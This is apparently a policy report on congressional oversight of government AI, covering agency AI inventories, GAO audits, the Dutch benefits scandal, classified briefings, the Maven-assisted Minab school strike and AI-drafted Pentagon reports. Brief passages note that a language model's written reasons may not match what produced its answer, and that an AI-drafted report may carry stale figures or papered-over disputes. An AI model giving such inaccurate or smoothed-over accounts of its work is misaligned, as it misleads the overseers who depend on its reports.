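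Vendors usually know what is in their products. OMB has told agencies to require suppliers, when appropriate, to disclose their use of AI, but those rules took effect only in late 2025 and don't help much with older contracts. Committees can write directly to the largest suppliers and ask which products they sell to the government contain AI and when they added it.

### What the auditors found

GAO has been checking the inventories since they began. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) looked at 20 agencies and found that only five had given complete information on every use. Two had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

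The IRS audit of March 2026 examined one agency in much more depth. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in 2022. It could keep 65 of them off the public list because they were sensitive or were research. Auditors found at least one fault in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses were listed without an expected benefit. One tool, which looks for employees who might misuse IRS systems, began in November 2022 but was not added to the inventory until June 2025.

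The auditors also found AI tools that were missing even from the internal list. The IRS's criminal investigators use several that gather information online to help build cases. Officials said the 2024 rules had been unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses under the clearer 2025 rules. This omission was more serious than the incomplete entries because the IRS's AI oversight team could not check tools it did not know about.

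The Small Business Administration, which supports small firms and guarantees their loans, did not publish a list of its AI uses until March 2026, two months late and more than three years after the law. The agency had used AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans since 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, and by 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses. According to a separate GAO report, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials could not explain why they had not published one before, citing poor records and staff turnover.

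Congress noticed part of the problem before the auditors reported. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, asked the agency why it had not reported AI it had publicly acknowledged using, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). This is among the easiest checks to make, since an aide only has to compare an agency's speeches and press releases with its list. After GAO's report, FedScoop reported that the House Small Business Committee had unanimously approved a bill requiring the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year.

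Audits are thorough but slow. GAO's audit of the IRS took almost two years, and the IRS cut its staff and retired several of the tools before GAO published its report.

### Complaints and court cases

Complaints and lawsuits usually come last because somebody has to be harmed first, but they can reveal systems that no inventory covers. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI in 2025, but Brookings notes that the inventories leave this out. Rogelberg reports that court documents later showed DOGE had used ChatGPT to flag grants connected with diversity. One museum lost $350,000 for a new heating and air-conditioning system.

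Complaints can reveal that an agency uses AI when an official happens to mention the software. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some lost many hours of help a week, and when they asked why, the nurses who assessed them said that the computer had decided. Legal aid lawyers sued and found that the software handled some conditions wrongly. If the nurses had said only that the rules had changed, the patients might never have known to ask about an algorithm.

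Committees can look for such cases before they reach court. Constituents often write to their representatives about a refused benefit or a delayed visa, and staff could note when several letters describe similar unexplained decisions. They could then ask the agency whether it used software to help make them.

### How Dutch members of parliament uncovered a scandal

In the Netherlands, members of parliament found one of the worst known cases of this kind by starting with the affected families. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The officials were not told why a family had scored high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

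Under the rules, a parent who came under suspicion and could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to several hundred families who used one childminding agency. A lawyer took up their cases, and in 2017 the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the authority had treated them unfairly.

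Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, a governing party, then kept questioning ministers. The Dutch constitution obliges ministers to give information that any single member requests, unless it would harm the interests of the state, so neither needed a committee's backing to demand an answer, whereas a member of Congress would. Omtzigt and Leijten often received incomplete answers, which they compared with what parents, the lawyer and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL had found. In December 2019 the junior finance minister resigned.

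Parliament then set up a committee that questioned witnesses under oath, including the prime minister. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The members of parliament had been investigating stopped payments and harsh repayment demands, not software. The Dutch data protection authority gave the clearest official account of the model, finding in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A public register might have revealed the model earlier, but an entry reading "selects applications for checking" would have alarmed few people, if any. Parents' complaints gave members a reason to ask how the selection worked.

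The case also shows how slow answers can harm people. Families who used the childminding agency lost their payments in 2014, and the government fell almost seven years later. In the years between, some parents lost their homes or jobs.

### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use, and each has gaps.

| | Who has to publish | Size | Main weakness |
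|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most federal agencies, by law | 3,611 uses in 2025 | Leaves out Defense and intelligence agencies |
| United Kingdom | Central government departments, by government policy | 33 records in January 2025 | Departments were slow to publish |
| Netherlands | Mostly voluntary | About 1,000 algorithms by 2025 | Missed most AI systems when auditors checked |
| Canada | Departments that automate decisions must publish an assessment; a wider register began in 2025 | About 400 systems in the first register | Early version, with short entries |

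The British standard requires more explanation than the American inventory does, including how the tool fits into the decision and what alternatives the department considered. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. The government made the standard compulsory for departments in 2024, but in March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which checks public spending, complained that only 33 records had appeared by January.

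The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, after the benefits scandal, and included simple algorithms as well as AI. In October 2024 the country's audit office asked government bodies what they used and counted 433 AI systems, of which about 5% were in the register. Like GAO's survey on facial recognition, which used a similar method, the audit found far more than the official record showed.

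Canada regulated automated decisions before it listed its AI systems. Since 2020, a department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision has had to answer a questionnaire, publish the result and follow rules that become stricter as the possible harm increases. For all but the lowest level of harm, it must also tell people that an automated system is involved. Of the four countries' rules, Canada's do the most to let affected people raise concerns. But these assessments covered only a small part of the government's AI. In 2024, university researchers searched news reports and official documents and listed about 300 automated tools across the Canadian government. The government published its own wider register in November 2025.

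A legislature could combine the American duty to list AI systems with the Canadian duty to notify people about them, so that a committee knows which systems exist and people can report the ones that go wrong.

### The agencies' case against longer lists

Agencies have fair reasons to resist more reporting. A good entry takes time, because someone who understands the rules has to meet with the team that runs the tool. The IRS's AI oversight team lost over three quarters of its staff in early 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. It also began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. Accepting them was probably right for a team that size, but it partly explains why GAO found so many faults.

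They also worry that the list may help the people the tools are meant to catch. A tax cheat who knew which items on a return raise the risk score could avoid them. The British welfare department has made the same argument for keeping details of its fraud-detection software private. But in December 2024, a document released under freedom of information law showed that the department had tested the software and found that it picked out people of some ages and nationalities more than others. Publishing that result told fraudsters very little, and the public had a strong interest in knowing it.

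Agencies can avoid much of the conflict by disclosing that a tool exists without disclosing how it works. The IRS can state on the public list that it uses AI to choose returns for audit, who supplied the tool and whether the agency has tested it for bias. It can keep the items that raise a return's score in a fuller version for committees. GAO suggested something similar for the IRS's criminal investigators, with a general entry in the main inventory and a separate, detailed list for sensitive uses.

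To save staff time, agencies could write less about low-risk tools and finish the high-impact entries first. Congressional staff could also read those first. At ten minutes an entry, one aide would need about 15 weeks to read the whole 2025 inventory, but less than two weeks to read the 445 high-impact uses. The 110 uses that agencies ruled out as high-impact would take another two or three days.

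## Overseeing secret uses

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to file AI inventories, so Congress oversees their AI mostly in closed sessions. How well it does this depends on who can attend and what they can do with what they hear.

### Who may see what

Members of Congress do not need security clearances because their election entitles them to see classified information. House members must first sign an oath not to reveal it. The executive still decides who needs to know, and it shares its most sensitive material with very few people.

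| Who | What they can usually see | Staff in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Secret briefings for a whole chamber, and the secret parts of some bills | Rarely |
| Armed services committees and defence appropriators | Military operations, weapons and most "special access" programmes, which have tighter rules than ordinary secrets | Cleared committee staff |
| Intelligence committees | Spying and most covert action | Cleared committee staff |
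| The "Gang of Eight": both parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee | Covert action that the president considers exceptionally sensitive | Usually none |
| The senior member of each party on each defence committee | Special access programmes that the defence secretary has exempted from normal reporting | Few or none |

Unlike members, staff need security clearances. The committees that deal with secrets have cleared staff, but most representatives' own aides cannot attend an intelligence briefing or discuss it with their boss afterwards. Members usually have to leave their notes behind.

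A member who learns something alarming in a secret briefing may have nobody to ask about it. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing for a few leaders on the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of communications. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. The public learned of the programme from the press more than two years later.

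Even a member who understands a secret may be unable to use it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not tell the public what the interpretation was. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked it in 2013, and Congress changed the law in 2015. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a chamber can punish its own members, and one who reveals a secret would probably lose a committee seat. Both chambers have a procedure for publishing a secret over the president's objection, but neither has used it to overrule a president.

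### Britain's single committee

The United Kingdom gives one committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee, access to secret material. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. Other MPs, including those on the Defence Committee, have no similar right to such material.

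The committee's reports are public, but the prime minister can remove passages from them, with asterisks marking the gaps. The prime minister can also delay a report. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019, and it came out in July 2020, after the December 2019 election.

The committee is weakest on military operations. In 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The committee examined the intelligence behind the strike and complained in 2017 that ministers had refused to show it important documents. It cannot normally investigate operations that are still under way. It also has few staff, and in 2025 it objected publicly that the Cabinet Office, which it helps to oversee, controlled its resources.

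### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who worked on national security law in the Biden White House, describes two obstacles to oversight, one inside the other. The inner box is the AI, whose users often cannot explain why it produced a particular result. The outer box is national security secrecy, which hides the AI and its results from the public, the courts and most of Congress. Deeks wants secret decisions to be lawful and competent, and wants officials to justify them and answer for them. An official who does not know why the software chose something cannot justify the choice, even to a committee with full access.

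Secret programmes were hard to understand even before modern AI. In 2009 the American government admitted to the court that supervises surveillance that nobody had a complete technical understanding of the system holding Americans' phone records. By then the National Security Agency had been breaking the court's rules for more than two years. Still, investigators with security clearances have managed to examine secret programmes in the past. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee reviewed about six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of terrorism suspects, though they finished years after the programme had ended. The summary that the committee published in 2014 contradicted much of what the agency had told Congress.

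Those investigators could read messages in which officials gave their reasons. A system that ranks targets may log its inputs and its ranking, but it leaves no comparable record of why it placed one site above another. If a language model writes out its reasons, they may not match what produced the answer. Deeks's inner box therefore adds to an old problem, and it will matter more as officials hand more of the judgement to software. The strike on a school in Minab, the best-known case so far, has been hard to investigate mainly because of the outer box.

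### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets, and staff can use it to plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

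On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Missiles also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian officials say more than 175 people died. American officials have told several news organisations that US forces were responsible. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to convince him of this.

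Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the school building a military target. It had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016, and the school had a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the targeting database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team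 reviewed the site.

The accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Bloomberg's sources described over-reliance on it, and some military personnel had expected Maven to notice when intelligence was out of date. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list over many years, and he thought AI might well have caught the mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and human error was the likely cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. The company also says it is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in it.

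In all of these accounts, the old record was wrong and people approved the target. They differ on whether reviewers checked less carefully because they trusted the software. Palantir has an interest in its own account, but it has since built extra AI to recheck the intelligence behind a target. That doesn't prove Maven was at fault, but it suggests that the earlier version of Maven left a gap some users didn't know about.

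### What Congress asked and what it got

On 12 March Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) led more than 120 House Democrats in asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. They asked for an answer by 20 March. The signers included Adam Smith and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the armed services and intelligence committees. Few opposition members have better access to secrets, so the two had either received no answer in private or wanted one they could repeat publicly.

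In July, 25 Democratic U.S. senators asked for the full, unredacted investigation, a version for the public, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. They cited press reports that investigators had submitted their findings in April. A Pentagon official replied through the press that "the investigation is ongoing," as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The most informative public testimony had come in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

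By October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again that month. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November, three weeks after the elections.

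The House version of the next defence policy bill would make the Pentagon send the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could delay the report indefinitely, and a fixed date would work better.

The Pentagon has been somewhat more open about its own losses. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. By mid-November the Army had finished a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages and had briefed at least three of the families, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The report isn't public either, but its completion suggests that nine months is long enough to investigate an attack from the first days of the war.

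### What nobody has established about Claude

Maven also contained Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents but cannot yet make targeting decisions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without records that only the Pentagon and perhaps Palantir hold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

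No public evidence shows whether Claude ever processed the record for the school. If the analyst's note sat in a separate system, as the press reports, Claude may have had no way to read it. A committee could settle much of this by asking for the logs, which should show whether anyone asked Claude about the site, which documents it could reach, what it returned and who read the result.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

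Congress learned a good deal about Claude's military use only because the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Axios reported that Hegseth had given the company until that Friday to back down. Anthropic refused, and the administration ordered agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The war began that Saturday, and according to Futurism the military kept relying on Claude during the offensive.

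Outsiders had to follow this through the news. A February letter from the campaign group Common Cause (2026) calling for congressional oversight cited the Axios story for the ultimatum. The group argued that Congress should make any changes to surveillance law that AI makes necessary, rather than leaving them to contract talks. The Pentagon could agree with part of this, since it objects to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out.

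The dispute became public because the company refused the Pentagon's terms. A supplier that accepts such terms has no reason to announce them, so lawmakers may know least about the contracts with the fewest limits. The armed services committees could require the Pentagon to send them the usage terms of every large AI contract and any limits the supplier sought but did not get. Most of these terms reveal nothing about operations, so the Pentagon would have little reason to classify them.

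### Section 1533 and its limits

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy law concerns future AGI, while section 1533 covers AI the Pentagon already uses. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Pentagon had to create a team under its chief AI officer by 1 June 2026. By June 2027 the team must finish a standard method for assessing AI models, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028, almost two years after the Minab strike.

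A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year and it is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Undeployed research systems don't count. Maven almost certainly qualifies, and an office assistant with thousands of users might. A tool that 40 specialists use to pick targets would not, however dangerous its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess systems outside this definition.

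The Pentagon also writes the standard and assesses its own systems against it, and the section does not require it to stop using a system that performs poorly. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, warns that the result may be less cautious than the law's wording. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

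The briefings required within 30 days of each step are the most useful part for Congress, though a late step delays its briefing too. Because the law sets a date for each step, a committee that had heard nothing by 1 July 2026 knew that either the team or the briefing was late. The law does not require a written or public version of the briefings. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that a separate section orders testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies.

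### New rules for AI in targeting

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Since 2023 Congress has required notice of changes to the directive, yearly reports on the weapons approved under it and, most recently, notice of waivers, but it has left the Pentagon free to rewrite the policy. On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it.

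Later that month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write much of the policy into law. It would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and ban using it to monitor or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a central store of incident reports. But the bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

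The House bill deals more directly with systems like Maven, which help people choose targets but do not fire weapons. It would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* indicates that negotiators were still working on a final text in early December.

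A rule requiring human judgement would probably not have saved the school, because several people judged the target and all started from the same wrong record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The Senate's store of incident reports would help with this checking if investigators had to file promptly and committees could read the reports. A rule on the age of intelligence might also help, for example by forbidding the military from approving a building as a target until someone has compared recent images of it with older ones.

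### The case for secrecy

A targeting system becomes easier to fool once an enemy knows how it works. If Iran learned that reviewers treated a separate gate and a painted playground as signs of a school, it could add both to a missile storage site. An enemy that knew where the data came from could plant false information there, and an enemy that saw the target list would know which sites to empty. Members of Congress sometimes leak. Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after showing a reporter a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. Soldiers may also speak more openly to investigators who will not publish their words.

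These are good reasons to hide how a system works, but weaker reasons to hide what went wrong at Minab. Iran knows that missiles hit the school, and officials have already told reporters about the unconnected database. Withholding the report now mostly deprives Congress of an official account it could question witnesses about.

### Oversight that keeps the secret

Cleared technical staff would do the most to help members in Rockefeller's position. Two or three engineers on each armed services committee could read system logs in a secure room and tell members which answers did not make sense. Committees can also borrow cleared auditors from the GAO. They should replace some engineers every few years so that the engineers do not come to champion the programmes they watch, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

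Inspectors general already hold security clearances. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published a report on Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen, and gave Congress a classified version. But the defence secretary can stop an inquiry into some secret matters if he explains why to Congress, and the president can fire the inspector general. Trump dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

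Since December 2025, Congress has required the Pentagon by law to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last, but sensitive details can go in a classified annex. Members can therefore discuss the waiver in public without revealing how the weapon works. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

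Notice after the fact suits operations that cannot wait for Congress. Presidents must already report covert action to at least the Gang of Eight, and the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about certain sensitive operations within 48 hours. Deeks has suggested a similar approach for the riskiest national security AI, with senior-level approval and notice to Congress. For strikes, Congress could require a first notice within 60 days of any credible report that an attack planned with AI had killed civilians, even if the investigation was unfinished. The notice would name the system, the date of the intelligence and the office that approved the target. For the Minab strike, it would have been due by the end of April.

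## Getting answers from agencies and companies

Congress could learn from a notice about a strike which AI system the military used, but members would still have to question the people who approved the target. Committees have several ways to do this, but the stronger ones take longer and fewer members can use them, so most inquiries start with a letter.

| Tool | Who can use it | How long it takes | How people evade it |
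|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Weeks, if an answer comes at all | Ignore it or answer an easier question |
| Briefing | Any member can ask, but committees are likelier to get one | Days to weeks | Send officials who know little, or classify the useful part |
| Voluntary hearing | A committee chair | A few weeks | Decline, send a deputy or promise to follow up |
| Document request | Any member can ask, but only a committee can threaten a subpoena | Weeks to months | Send the useful pages last, among thousands of others |
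| Required report | Congress, by law | Often six months to a year | Deliver it late or fill it with generalities |
| Subpoena | The chair or a majority of the committee | Days to issue, months or years to enforce | Claim a legal privilege and wait for the next election |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Months for the vote, then possibly years in court | Count on the Justice Department not to prosecute |

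Agencies and companies don't have to answer a letter from a legislator. In November 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats asked 12 suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security, including Palantir and NEC, about their contracts and nondisclosure agreements (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If the companies ignore a dated and specific request, a committee chair can more easily justify a subpoena later.

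Legislators write some letters partly for the press. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November on President Trump's use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They wanted to know how his staff keep records of his questions and the answers, and an official could explain that in an hour. They also called Elon Musk's chatbot Grok "Hitler-friendly", which probably got them more coverage and made an answer less likely.

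Agencies usually choose who speaks at their briefings. In April the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State and Energy departments briefed two House committees on chip export controls, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). The Commerce Department, which issues the export licences, was not among them.

Witnesses can refuse to attend a voluntary hearing or drop out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came off the witness list before the Senate Banking Committee's 3 December hearing on the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Foreign companies have even less reason to cooperate. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms refused to meet advisers to Congress who visited in July. A subpoena would also be hard to enforce against them unless they had staff or property in the United States.

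A chair can also replace a hearing with a transcribed interview, in which members or staff question someone in private for hours. Staff have time to follow up on answers, and the witness has no audience to perform for, but the public may wait months for the transcript or never see it. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee arranged to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said the interview should not replace a public hearing. The Intelligence Committee's chairman kept his committee out of the interviews, so members who had received regular intelligence briefings on the subject could not take part.

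### Enforcing a subpoena

Subpoenas work better against companies than against officials. A chamber can vote to hold someone in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, but the department works for the president and does not normally prosecute officials who withhold something on his orders. The other option is a civil lawsuit. The House Judiciary Committee sued Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, after subpoenaing him in April 2019. He did not answer its questions until June 2021, behind closed doors and under a different president.

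Backpage, a classified-advertising website that senators suspected of helping sex traffickers, resisted a Senate subpoena in 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take its chief executive to court, a judge ordered him to comply that August, and the committee published its findings in January 2017. The Senate succeeded, but an AI company that resisted for as long could release several new models before handing over any documents about the first.

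British committees can also send for people and papers, but in modern times Parliament has not fined or jailed anyone for refusing. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg declined repeated invitations from a House of Commons committee. That November the committee learned that an American software developer who had sued Facebook was visiting London with some of the company's internal emails. It made him hand them over and published a selection within weeks.

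### Why the majority holds the subpoena

The House and Senate give subpoena power to committees, which act by majority vote. Most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. In many Senate committees, the chair needs either the agreement of the senior opposition member or a committee vote. Keeping this power with the majority is sensible, because a company could otherwise receive conflicting orders from both parties, and enforcement needs a majority anyway. But when one party holds Congress and the White House, the members who most want to investigate are in the minority and cannot compel anyone to answer.

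The minority can occasionally get round this. In July 2025 three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A 1928 law also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from agencies, though the courts have not settled whether members can sue when an agency refuses. Germany gives the minority much more power. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force parliament to set up a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of the committee's members can insist on hearing a witness.

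In the United States, Democrats will take control of Congress, and with it the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. They will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Ed Markey posted that they would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and Raskin and Garcia will probably be able to ask their questions about Grok as committee chairs.

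House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs will have to issue their own after their committees have adopted rules and hired staff. Trump will still control the Justice Department and can still claim that a president's conversations are confidential. Companies are therefore likely to produce documents well before agencies do, and a committee that wants to know what Commerce told Nvidia might find out sooner from Nvidia. The new majorities can also put conditions in spending bills, and Trump could not veto those conditions without vetoing the whole bill.

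### Required reports

Congress can also require reports by law. The number of new reports and briefings it required from the Pentagon rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). Some of these requirements came from the committee reports that accompany bills. Agencies usually follow committee reports, although they are not law.

A report to Congress can be delayed before anyone starts writing it. The Pentagon's legislative affairs office told GAO that it took three to six months to find the reporting requirements in new laws and assign them. Vague wording adds to the delay because officials cannot tell which office should respond. Three parts of the department said they typically contested 10 to 20%, 10 to 25% and 25 to 50% of the reports assigned to them. If a law allows 180 days for a report, the right office may learn of it with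 almost no time left.

Nobody consistently tracked how many reports were late. About two-thirds of the active requirements depended on some other event, so they had no fixed due date. The House set this kind of deadline when it demanded the report on the Minab school strike within 30 days of its completion. Some reports were listed as late after they had arrived because the office had not closed their entries in its tracking system. Congressional staff had no easy way to find old reports, most of which had come on paper.

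Congress probably asks for too many reports. Elizabeth Field, who directed the audit, said that Pentagon officials and congressional staff both questioned whether all the reports were necessary, according to Federal News Network. But a report that few people read can still matter to the one aide who needs it, and neither side had good data on which reports people used. A committee could collect that data with little effort by listing the reports it received last year and asking its staff which ones led to a question, a hearing or a change in a bill.

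### Reports written by AI

The Pentagon says it is using AI to write reports that Congress requires. On 12 June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described loading papers into an AI tool and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* cites similar remarks on 23 April by another official, Jacob Glassman, who described asking a short-staffed team to try the Pentagon's AI platform. A week later, the team told him the result was its best report in five years. Rogelberg notes that Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot judge it.

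Michael argues that the reports are repetitive, take a lot of work and have only a handful of readers, according to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*. He is right about much of this. If all 1,429 requirements took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 137 people for a year, and many of those people could be running the programmes that Congress wants to know about. A model may also write more clearly than a tired official, and a report that arrives before the vote is more useful than a better one that arrives after it. Staff are supposed to review the model's draft and remain responsible for it.

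The danger is that staff will review a model's draft lightly because it reads well. A model given last year's report and a folder of recent papers may repeat a figure that nobody has updated, or turn a dispute between two offices into a sentence that both would accept. Staff who write a report themselves have to call the programme office when a number looks odd, and some of the 200 hours presumably went on such calls. A busy congressional aide may also ask a different model to summarise the report, which could then pass from the Pentagon to a committee without anyone on either side having checked a figure in it.

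A committee can prevent this without banning AI drafting by asking how many of the five hours went into checking, and who did it. Staff can also pick three figures from each important report and ask the agency for the record behind each one. If the official who signed the report can't find the records or explain the figures, the committee should send the report back, whether or not AI drafted it.

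### A model clause

Careful wording could prevent several of these failures. The clause below, on AI systems that suggest military targets, would fit in the annual defence policy law.

(a) By 1 March each year, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer shall tell the congressional defence committees, for each AI system that suggested targets in the previous calendar year, how many of those targets staff approved, how many they rejected, and how many approved targets the Department later found it had misidentified.

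(b) The Officer shall attach a spreadsheet showing the monthly figures for each system and the date of its latest test. The Officer may put these in a classified annex but shall publish the totals.

(c) The Officer shall name the official who checked each total against the original records and identify any part of the report that an AI system drafted.

(d) The Government Accountability Office shall compare a sample of the figures with the original records and report to the committees within 120 days. The Department shall provide the records within 15 days of a request.

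(e) If the committees have not received a complete report by the due date, the Office of the Secretary of Defense may not spend the last quarter of its travel budget for that fiscal year until they do.

Paragraph (a) names an officer and a calendar date, so the department doesn't have to spend months deciding whose job it is to answer. Officials also cannot answer it by describing their policies. In 2025 the Pentagon could truthfully have written that it had a responsible AI strategy with 64 planned efforts, a division with ten authorised posts and a working council. GAO's October 2026 audit found that 29 of the efforts were unfinished, only three of the posts were filled and the council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects,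 and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

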